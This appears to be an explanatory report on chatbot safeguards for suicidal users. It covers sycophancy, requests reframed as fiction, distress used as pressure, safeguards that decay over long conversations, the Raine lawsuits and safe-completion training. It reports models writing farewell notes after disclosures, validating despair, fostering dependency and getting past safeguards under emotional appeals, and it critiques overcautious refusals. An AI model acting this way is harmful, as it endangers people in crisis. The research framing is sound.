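Warmth and sycophancy are harder to separate in training than in principle. The experiments in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) changed a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, and its replies also became less warm. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in its late 2025 models. When it had these models continue older conversations that might have become sycophantic, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus.

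Yet Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time when it had to continue conversations in which users had described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic hadn't selected the first set of conversations for bad replies, and many of them may have needed no correction. Still, a model that rarely pushes back in general can evidently do so when a user is in distress. Anthropic attributed part of its newer models' improvement in conversations about suicide to their ability to acknowledge users' beliefs without reinforcing them.

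Training experiments also suggest that models can be both warm and safe. According to *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary warmth training made models less safe, but training them with less agreeable personas made them safer while keeping their replies warmer than the original models'. Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task, with firm replies to mistaken users and warm ones to people seeking emotional support. This raised the share of non-sycophantic answers in their Llama model from 3.7% to 9.6%, but the model still agreed with users most of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of disagreement that is both warm and honest, such as replies by skilled therapists, but leave open whether models can learn to preserve both qualities.

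## Can users obtain harmful help by reframing a request or by using distress as pressure?

A model that tends to agree with users may give in to a plain request. Users can also reframe a request as fiction, research or a routine task, or pressure the model by describing what they will suffer if it refuses. Reframing still works on current models, but mainly for obtaining material such as stories about suicide rather than dangerous information. Researchers have hardly studied the use of distress as pressure.

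### Three people, one message

Suppose the woman in the earlier example asks for a short story in which a character says goodbye to her sister, instead of a note about her cat. A novelist and a safety researcher send the same request. The novelist needs a scene for a book, the researcher wants to see whether the chatbot will write it, and the woman intends to copy out the goodbye and send it.

People who test safeguards often borrow the word "attacker" from computer security, where the attacker and the victim are usually different people. But a suicidal user who gets past a chatbot's safeguard is both the attacker and the person the safeguard exists to protect. Locking her out would keep the harmful material from her, but it would also end what may be her only conversation about wanting to die. The threat of a ban is also a poor deterrent for someone who expects to die soon. The chatbot therefore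 has to withhold the harmful material and still look after the person who tried to get it.

A user who reframes a request may not think of herself as deceiving anyone. Some people hide their reason for asking because they are ashamed or fear that someone will call the police. Others may start a story for its own sake and gradually make it about themselves. The chatbot receives the same words in each case, and most people who send them probably have an innocent purpose.

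Tests can show what a model will produce, but not how often people at risk obtain it. In an August 2025 Associated Press story carried by TribLive, the researcher Ryan McBain doubted that the sort of tricks testers had used would be common in real conversations. He was more concerned with how chatbots answer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. His doubt is reasonable for elaborate tricks, which take time and some knowledge of how safeguards work. It applies less to requests for stories and letters, which people make every day without any trickery.

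### What current models still do

The best evidence on such requests comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. On August 31, 2026, it published an evaluation of 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and had them hold more than 50,000 conversations with the models. The conversations averaged about 20 messages each, much longer than those in *DistressBench*.

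Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are more exploratory, and Transluce noticed some of them only during the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and supplied anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, to make the simulated users more realistic.

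Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users with human support more often than older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. The newer models were willing to help with creative writing even when details suggested that the story might be about the user's own suicide. In a few cases they helped with practical preparations for death, such as farewell notes to family.

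The note about the cat belongs with these tasks. It is less obviously about death than a farewell letter, so a model that writes the letter will probably write the note too.

Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" when such a task comes from someone in distress. Poor detection can't be the whole explanation, because Transluce also found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. A model may urge the user to seek support, which usually means it has picked up some sign of trouble, and then supply the suicide-related story or farewell note anyway. Rein and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it.

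Responses that mix harmful material with expressions of concern are still an improvement, because older models were more likely to supply the material with no expression of concern. A user who receives both the material and a referral to a helpline may still call it.

Transluce built many of its simulated users as difficult cases, so its rates don't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use. It could test the older models only through developer interfaces, and people who used them in an app may have had different experiences. For newer models, Transluce compared the two and found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. Benchmarks that test models through developer interfaces may therefore be less misleading than they first appear.

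Transluce also depended on companies whose models it was judging. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it privileged access under legal agreements. Transluce has published a template of these agreements, along with its transcripts and scoring rules, so others can check its results.

Chatbot responses appear worse in records of real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identified 69 messages in which participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The sample is small and concentrates on conversations that had reinforced delusions, so these aren't rates for ordinary users. The logs also predate March 2026, so they don't cover the newest models in Transluce's evaluation, which came out that July.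 Still, the logs show that chatbots have given harmful replies to real people, not only to simulated users.

### When the stated purpose changes

For dangerous information, as opposed to stories and letters, Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* reported in 2025 that most of the chatbots tested dropped an initial refusal once the stated context changed.

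That result is now out of date for suicide and self-harm. The same researchers, Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca, later tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that most models withstood repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. Safeguards for other conditions, including eating disorders and substance use, often failed, especially when the user's intent was hidden. The most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had an 81% failure rate on sensitive mental health questions.

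This uneven improvement suggests that developers have trained models to be careful about suicide, but that the models haven't become much better at working out why someone is asking. Such training protects users who mention suicide while asking for dangerous information, but gives less protection to those with a different risk, such as an eating disorder, or those whose request doesn't mention suicide.

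### Distress as leverage

Users can use distress as pressure by tying it to a demand, for example by threatening self-harm unless the model provides something. The threat may be a lie, but it may also be both sincere and strategic, made by someone in real danger who has decided that nothing else will get a response.

None of the studies described so far tested whether such a threat makes a current model provide something it would otherwise withhold. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that emotional appeals and similar role play got past models' safeguards in 4.9% of trials, compared with 2.7% for technical disguises. This comparison doesn't include plain requests, so it can't show how much the emotion added. The models it tested are also at least a year and a half old.

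The results of related experiments differ even in the direction of the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models became less accurate when users expressed sadness, whereas emotional remarks raised the honesty scores of Shi and colleagues' small models. Neither experiment involved a threat or a dangerous request.

Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by giving a model four versions of the same request: plain, accompanied by distress, tied to a threat of self-harm, and as insistent as the threat but unemotional. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of the threat from that of insistence. The researchers would have to keep the wording and any harmful output private.

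The closest evidence concerns a milder demand, that the chatbot stop recommending help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

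Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 of the ten refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. A polite "no thanks" was often enough to stop the recommendations, without threats or deception.

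Nepal and colleagues compared successive versions of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. It could fall only slightly in the Claude models, where it was already close to zero. The cause of the decline can't be determined from this study.

However, a model can stop repeating a referral without complying with a harmful request. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. GPT-5.6 Luna did well on both measures. It repeated the referral through an average of 8.17 of the user's refusals and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject.

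A person trained in Question, Persuade, Refer would try to find out why the user didn't want help. Perhaps an earlier call to a crisis line went badly, or the user can't afford treatment. Only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked about such obstacles. The chatbots that stopped referring users to help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make the user less likely to turn to anyone else.

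The severity of the user's disclosure made a modest difference. Chatbots persisted through 1.26 more refusals when the user had disclosed an intention to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead, and they were much more likely to return to the referral after the subject changed. Responses varied far more between chatbots than between levels of severity.

The simulated user had no age or history and always declined in the same scripted words, whereas real people hesitate, explain themselves and change their minds. Nepal and colleagues also don't claim to know how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral, because nobody has tested which approach makes people more likely to seek help.

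### Conditional threats in hospitals

Psychiatrists have long experience with patients who say they will kill themselves unless the hospital admits them. Hospitals create part of this incentive, since acute suicide risk is at the top of most lists of reasons for admission. Someone with nowhere to sleep may learn that saying they are suicidal will get them admitted when homelessness alone will not.

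In *Characteristics and Six-Month Outcome of Patients who use Suicide Threats*, Lambert and Bonner compared 45 suicidal patients who had used such threats with 92 who had not. Those who had used threats were more likely to be homeless, in legal difficulty or dependent on drugs or alcohol. Few patients in either group attempted suicide over the next six months.

Lambert (2002), in *Seven-Year Outcomes of Patients Evaluated for Suicidality*, followed up the same 137 patients, who had come to a veterans' hospital in 1993 and 1994. He counted a threat as conditional if the patient had linked it to the admission decision or had later acknowledged exaggerating to be admitted.

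| Outcome after about seven years | Conditional threats (45 patients) | Other suicidal patients (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or highly suspected suicides | 0 | 10 |
| Patients who made a serious attempt | 4 | 17 |
| Deaths from any cause | 2 | 18 |

Four of the 45 patients in the first row, or 9%, later harmed themselves badly enough to need hospital care, so a conditional threat is not necessarily an empty one. The absence of suicides is weak evidence of low suicide risk because the group is so small. If the true risk over seven years were 5%, a group of 45 would still have no suicides about one time in ten.

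Lambert called his findings tentative. About 95% of the patients were men, most were middle-aged, and all came to a single hospital. He relied largely on records and couldn't trace everyone who had moved away. Homeless patients may have been harder to follow, which could have hidden suicides or attempts in the group that made conditional threats. Other emergency-department research is consistent with both parts of his result. None of the patients diagnosed as feigning died by suicide in the following year, but they were more likely than other patients to return after harming themselves.

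Doctors fairly often suspect patients of feigning symptoms. *Malingering in the Psychiatric Emergency Department* (2018) asked psychiatrists at a New York hospital to fill in a questionnaire after assessing each patient, with 405 usable responses. They strongly or definitely suspected 20% of patients of inventing or exaggerating symptoms for practical gain. Suicidal thoughts were the most commonly doubted symptom, and admission was the most common suspected aim. The hospital admitted 4% of these patients, compared with 48% of those nobody suspected.

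The study recorded the psychiatrists' suspicions but could not check them independently. It also notes that feigning can be an adaptive response to adversity and may reveal an unmet need. For example, a patient who lies about suicidal thoughts to get a bed for the night still needs somewhere to sleep.

A chatbot is in a worse position to judge because it usually has only a few messages from a stranger. The New York psychiatrists met each patient, spoke to other people where they could, and could keep someone under observation. Even clinicians who know a patient well can't predict suicide reliably. Some people with borderline personality disorder think about suicide daily for months or years, and *Suicidality in Borderline Personality Disorder* explains that such thoughts are too common to predict who will act on them.

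The demands also differ. Patients in these studies wanted care or shelter, so a hospital that believed a false threat lost the use of a bed, whereas a chatbot user may be demanding something that is dangerous in itself. Psychiatric admission isn't clearly protective, though. *Beyond risk* reports that it doesn't appear to prevent suicide, and that the suicide rate in the three months after discharge is about 100 times the global average. The article acknowledges that this may be because hospitals admit the people in greatest danger.

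### Does it matter whether the threat is sincere?

The model can refuse a request for dangerous material without knowing whether the user is really at risk. If the user is at risk, providing the material increases that risk. If the user is lying, providing it rewards the lie and gives dangerous material to someone whose purpose is unknown. A user who finds that a threat works can also tell thousands of others online.

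The argument can be written as a sum:

extra harm from giving in = p × d + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the probability that the threat is sincere, and d is the change in a sincere user's risk if the model provides the material instead of withholding it and offering support. The harm from rewarding a false threat is c, measured on the same scale. If d and c are both positive, giving in does harm whatever the value of p.

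Refusing could push a desperate person to act, and d includes that possibility because it compares the person's risk after each response. No study has measured d for chatbots, but it is very likely to be positive for dangerous information, since research on lethal means supports limiting access to them in a crisis. A kind and attentive refusal should also provoke fewer people than an abrupt one.

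According to Northeastern University, Canca argues that withholding harmful information is useful even when people can find it elsewhere, because suicidal impulses can pass during the delay. A chatbot can also produce detailed, tailored guidance much faster than someone could assemble it from other sources.

The argument fails when the request is harmless. Imagine a man threatens to hurt himself unless the chatbot helps him finish a job application tonight. Helping him is not dangerous and may calm him, so d is zero or negative. Suppose 1,000 people send such messages, 200 of them sincerely, and refusing raises each sincere person's risk of serious self-harm by one percentage point. A policy of never rewarding threats would then lead to two more people seriously harming themselves. In return, it would stop the other 800 from using a threat to get help the chatbot would have given them anyway.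 These numbers are invented, but refusing would be worse with any plausible values.

In the man's case, the chatbot should help with the application as it would for anyone, and also ask him about the threat. It shouldn't respond to the threat by giving him anything dangerous or withholding ordinary help.

The woman's note shows why this can't be applied mechanically, since it is worrying only because of what she disclosed earlier. Distress can therefore justify more caution about a request, though it should never make dangerous material easier to get. The demand to stop mentioning helplines is also hard to handle. Agreeing provides nothing dangerous, and repeating the same number ten times may drive the user away, but a chatbot that stops mentioning helplines altogether has let the user remove a safeguard.

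### The incentive to hide distress

If a chatbot becomes more cautious when users disclose distress, and responds mainly with restrictions, they get less from it than if they had said nothing, so they have a reason not to disclose. Hospitals create the opposite incentive. Patients who say they are suicidal can get shelter and attention, so some exaggerate.

If the model responded to the woman's remark about not waking up by giving her a helpline number and ending the discussion, she might open a new conversation the next night and ask for the note without mentioning how she feels. The model would then receive a harmless request and have no reason to hesitate, unless it had stored a memory of the previous evening. The company's classifiers would record one fewer disclosure, which could look like a fall in distress.

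*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) accepts that avoiding users in crisis can protect them from unreliable guidance and deliberate misuse, but warns that a teenager who opens up for the first time and receives a standard helpline message may be less willing to try again. This is a hypothetical example, and the paper doesn't report how often it happens.

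The people at greatest risk may also have the most to lose from speaking openly. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people, which is worrying because feeling like a burden is linked to suicidal desire. The more severe a participant's condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis.

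This preference fits a pattern that clinicians call help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. But the preference doesn't prove that people hide their distress from chatbots, since someone can dislike escalation and still be candid. Varadarajan and colleagues also relied on self-reports from an online research panel, and no study described here has followed users over time to see whether they disclose less after a chatbot restricts them.

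Hospital patients may also conceal suicidal thoughts. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) examined emergency patients' screening answers and their outcomes over the following year, and found that asking about suicidal thoughts was not a sensitive way to identify those at risk of suicide. Some patients may have concealed their thoughts, while others may not have had any until after they went home. Either way, a model shouldn't treat the absence of a disclosure as proof that a user is safe.

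Developers can't remove the incentive by giving distressed users whatever they ask for, since that would encourage threats and further endanger people at risk. They can have the model respond to disclosure with something useful, such as a longer conversation, a question about what makes it hard to seek help, and an honest explanation of what it is withholding and why. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked honesty above warmth, so some users might accept a plain explanation more readily than a soothing evasion. The woman NPR described had told a chatbot what she kept from her therapist and family, and if someone like her stops telling the chatbot too, nobody will know she needs help.

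## Why do safeguards weaken over long conversations?

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. The company said ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The woman in the earlier example might therefore be asked carefully about suicide on the first evening, then get help with a farewell letter a month later.

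In 2023, Microsoft found that long conversations with its Bing chatbot were more likely to drift from the intended tone, so it temporarily capped their length. Morrin recounts this in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article by psychosis researchers and others.

OpenAI described the decline but didn't explain it. Several causes are plausible, and more than one may contribute in the same conversation.

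### Training on short exchanges

Most safety training uses single harmful prompts and feedback on isolated replies, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026). A model trained this way has had plenty of practice at answering a disclosure in an opening message but much less at answering one that comes after 200 messages of jokes, complaints and confidences, so its training may not carry over fully.

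Models also tend to perform worse as their input gets longer, a problem known as context rot. Morrin cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did worse over several turns than in a single turn. That finding is about general performance rather than safety, but it suggests how a safeguard could weaken. If the woman wrote 150 messages ago that she hoped she wouldn't wake up, the model may still have that message in its context but give it little weight.

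One comparison suggests that training can affect how well safeguards hold up over long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published a 40-turn test of responses about suicide and self-harm. Morrin reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version stayed more stable. Length alone therefore doesn't make the decline inevitable, but comparing two versions can't show which change to the model was responsible.

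### Earlier replies as precedent

A chat model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it has gone along with the user in those replies, the most likely continuation is to go along again. A model that has spent a week agreeing with a user that she is a burden would have to break that pattern to disagree.

The best evidence for this comes from SIM-VAIL, an automated test that Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study on August 7, 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health (*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*).

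Weilnhammer and colleagues had an AI model play 30 users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or making suffering seem admirable. Every user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. The researchers told the simulated users not to ask for self-harm instructions, so any harm had to come from how the chatbot handled less obvious messages.

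An AI judge then rated each turn from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk, including failing to respond properly to self-harm, endorsing risky actions and inviting the user to become dependent on the chatbot.

Concerning behaviour tended to increase as the conversations went on, and it rose more steeply with users who had mania or psychosis than with users who had depression. But some conversations stayed at low risk throughout, and in others the risk rose and then fell. The rest either escalated gradually or became risky soon after the first turn and stayed that way.

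Weilnhammer and colleagues explain the escalation as a loop. For example, a depressed user says everything is hopeless, and the chatbot replies that it is understandable to want to withdraw from people. The user feels understood, withdraws further and returns feeling more hopeless, and the chatbot validates that too. Each reply might look supportive on its own, as sycophantic replies often do.

Concerning replies could become more common over a conversation because earlier replies influence later ones, because the simulated user becomes more difficult, or both. To test whether earlier replies matter, researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, and the later exchanges became safer, the University of Oxford reports. This is good evidence that an early mistake has lasting effects, but it doesn't show how the effect occurs. The replacement changed the text that the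 chatbot was continuing, and it may also have changed what the simulated user said next.

SIM-VAIL's conversations had a median of eight turns and a maximum of ten, so they can't show what happens after hundreds of turns. Because eight turns is not much text for a modern model, context rot is an unlikely explanation for a rise that appears so soon.

All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier. Newer chatbots were generally safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. Grok 4 had the highest average score for concerning behaviour and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, although it also played the simulated users. The automated ratings agreed substantially with clinicians' ratings. Oxford warns against treating the results as estimates of how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users deliberately pressured the chatbots.

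### Warning signs scattered across messages

Over several weeks, the woman might mention that she is sleeping badly, say she has stopped answering her friends, ask how to close an old bank account and finally ask for the note about her cat. Each message has an ordinary explanation, so a classifier that scores them one at a time might not flag any of them.

Suppose that each of these signs is three times as common among people at risk of suicide as among other users. One sign then triples the odds that she is at risk. If the signs occur independently, four of them multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The true figure would be lower because the signs overlap, since losing a job could lead to all four. It would still be well above the factor of three from any single message.

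The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Arnaiz-Rodriguez found that models handle hints poorly even when they receive only one message. By August 2026, OpenAI had told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect warning signs that emerge over time.

Starting a new conversation removes any bad precedents set in the old one, but it can also hide from the model what the user disclosed there. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was researching how to make a model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

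### Repeated chances to fail

Even a model that doesn't deteriorate has more opportunities to make a serious mistake in a longer conversation. If it has the same chance p of failing at every turn, and the turns are independent, then over n turns:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of failing on each turn, the chance of at least one failure in 100 turns is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

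| Turns | Failure chance of 0.1% per turn | Failure chance of 1% per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

The model in the right-hand column would score 99% safe on a benchmark of single replies, but someone who confides in it every night for months would almost certainly receive at least one harmful reply.

Real turns are not independent, however. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, because some users are more vulnerable or write in ways that models misread. If one user in ten faces a 10% chance of failure at every turn and the others face none, the average is still 1% per turn. After 100 turns, nearly everyone in that tenth has had a harmful reply, so the overall share is about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if every user faced the same 1% risk. The total number of failures is the same, but they all fall on a tenth of users, who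 may be the least able to cope.

Each harmful reply also sets a precedent that makes another more likely. A further message can sometimes help, though, because it gives the model another chance to notice the danger, and some of the SIM-VAIL conversations did recover.

### Do individual replies get worse?

Repeated chances don't fully explain why safeguards weaken, because later replies can also be less safe than the first. In a test by Salmani and Lewis, published in September 2026, a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful request. Depending on the model and the request, 85 to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61% of sixth replies and 15 to 44% of fifty-first replies.

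These rates don't apply directly to people in distress. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models on two requests, neither about self-harm, and used a single classifier to judge the safety of every reply. They suggest that earlier concessions and uneven attention to long texts may have helped weaken the safeguards, but their experiment doesn't isolate a cause. It does show that unsafe replies can become worse as well as more common.

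The long transcripts that accompany *DistressBench* are more directly relevant but harder to interpret. In these 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, published by Rein and colleagues, human testers tried to make one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, behave badly. Eighteen conversations contained at least one violation. Sycophantic engagement was the most common, occurring in 15 conversations, while emotional dependency and reinforcement of psychosis each occurred in 10.

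The testers labelled whole conversations rather than individual replies, so nobody can tell from the labels where a safeguard first failed or whether the model got worse as a conversation went on. They found violations in about 90% of conversations, but a model with a constant 5.6% chance of a violation in each of 40 exchanges would produce about the same proportion.

Most tests are also far shorter than the conversations that worry clinicians. Morrin writes that newer multi-turn tests tend to use about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. He argues that researchers should check short tests against much longer ones and report when problems first appear and whether they persist, which a score for the final reply would not show.

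### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known account of such a long exchange comes from a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. OpenAI published its statement about long conversations the same day, as Bloomberg Law noted in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In the statement, OpenAI mentioned recent "heartbreaking cases" without naming any, and acknowledged a general weakness but did not admit fault in Adam's death.

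Adam's family alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and drew him further into despair, whereas a trusted person might have responded with concern and encouraged him to get professional help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The complaint also alleges that the chatbot engaged in harmful conversation for months, helped him write a farewell note and kept him from reaching out to family and friends (Arshad, *Fortune*, 2025).

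*From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raine family, accuses OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market despite clear safety problems. The Raines expected to produce evidence that OpenAI's own safety team had objected to the release. Their complaint also contends that OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. A block might have kept dangerous information from Adam, but one that ended the conversation would have carried the risks of abrupt withdrawal described earlier.

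In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that Adam's full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating back to several years before he first used ChatGPT.

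OpenAI's count of referrals and the family's allegations could both be accurate if the chatbot gave mixed responses. The total doesn't show whether the safeguards weakened. If most of the 100 referrals came in the early weeks, that would fit the decline OpenAI described. A steady rate would suggest mixed responses throughout.

In such cases, the company and the family may also disagree about who is responsible when a user gets around a safeguard. The company may call it misuse of its product, while the family may argue that a safeguard is defective if a distressed teenager can get around it. The misuse argument is weak when the safeguard exists to protect that user, and weaker still if the safeguard faded without the user trying to weaken it.

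### Where the lawsuits stand

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the Raine case with 11 other cases against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the request, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge could be appointed to oversee them.

By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a maker can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and that these rules don't apply. The families argue that design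 choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects. If they win on this point, they could argue that safeguards that become less reliable with use are defects too.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on the same day that the families did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. One family lost a 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's statement. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that the chatbot later steered his conversations with it towards dark philosophical ideas, and that it helped him with a practical task after he had disclosed suicidal thoughts. If a court finds this accurate, serious failures continued after OpenAI had promised to strengthen its safeguards.

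State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight October suits are separate but coordinated and share large passages of text.

The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The harms they list include promoting suicide, assisting with it and failing to discourage it. They also say that sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion build dependency, and they point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. Because the main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

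### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old mentioned earlier, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents chose not to sue, but her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has told the family's story publicly and pressed the AI industry to change. She gave NPR the log of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT, nearly 1,800 pages covering several months.

Rottenberg used ChatGPT as a therapist named Harry. Her family learned about the conversations only months after her death, when her best friend asked to look at her laptop.

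ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected with a person trained to assess suicide risk.

Reiley believes that the chatbot prevented her daughter from opening up to others. Talking to ChatGPT may have given her just enough relief to put off telling anyone else. But she might have told nobody even without it, since people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and doctors long before chatbots existed. We can't tell from the log which is true.

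### Why the transcripts can't settle the cause

The claims about the Raine case come from opposing sides in a lawsuit, and each side has reason to emphasise the parts of the record that help it. What ChatGPT wrote to Rottenberg is better established, because NPR had her full log and its account wasn't shaped by a lawsuit, but how those messages affected her is still unknown.

Establishing what caused either death would require knowing what would have happened if the chatbot had responded differently or had not been there. Suicide usually has several interacting causes. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, if OpenAI describes them accurately, show that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT. The chatbot could still have contributed to his death, because a harmful reply may do the most damage to someone who is already at risk.

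A transcript is a poor guide to a person's state of mind. Morrin points out that two people in very different states can write similar messages, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

These cases came to public attention because someone died. A
 chatbot that persuaded another user to call a friend would lead to no lawsuit and probably no news story. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that more than a million people a week were writing to ChatGPT about possible suicidal plans or intent, so some users would die by suicide even if every reply were faultless. The number of known deaths therefore can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk overall.

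Civil juries generally decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, based on evidence about one person. So a jury could reasonably hold OpenAI responsible for a death without establishing how often long conversations do harm.

Morrin proposes collecting that evidence through clinicians, who would report episodes that seem connected with chatbots and ask patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers could link the transcripts to later hospital admissions and self-harm, then compare how conversations developed with what happened to the people in them, including those who recovered.

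## Which safeguards reduce harmful compliance, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to reduce harmful compliance through training, the instructions and notes a model receives before answering, software that monitors the conversation, and the involvement of another person. Some of these safeguards have almost no downside for users, but others can cut off a person in crisis or reveal to a mother something her daughter wanted to keep private. Nearly all measurements of these safeguards come from the companies that make the models.

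### Scoring the reply instead of the request

In refusal training, the developer sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then rewards the model for answering the acceptable ones and declining the rest. This suits plainly dangerous requests, but not the woman's note about her cat, which could belong in either group depending on what she means to do.

Safe completion scores the reply instead. Any answer within the safety limits can earn a reward, and more useful answers earn more. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the aim as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and responding cautiously where that is safe.

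A simple reward of this kind multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = safety × helpfulness

A reply that does very badly on either score earns almost nothing. Suppose a judge has read the woman's whole conversation, including her remark about not waking up, and counts a reply as helpful if it serves her interests. The judge might give these invented scores:

| Reply to her request for the note | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
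|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the note and adds a helpline number | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Declines and closes the subject | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Asks whether she is thinking about suicide and leaves the note for later | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

If the developer had marked her request as unacceptable, refusal training could have given the curt refusal full marks. Here it earns the least.

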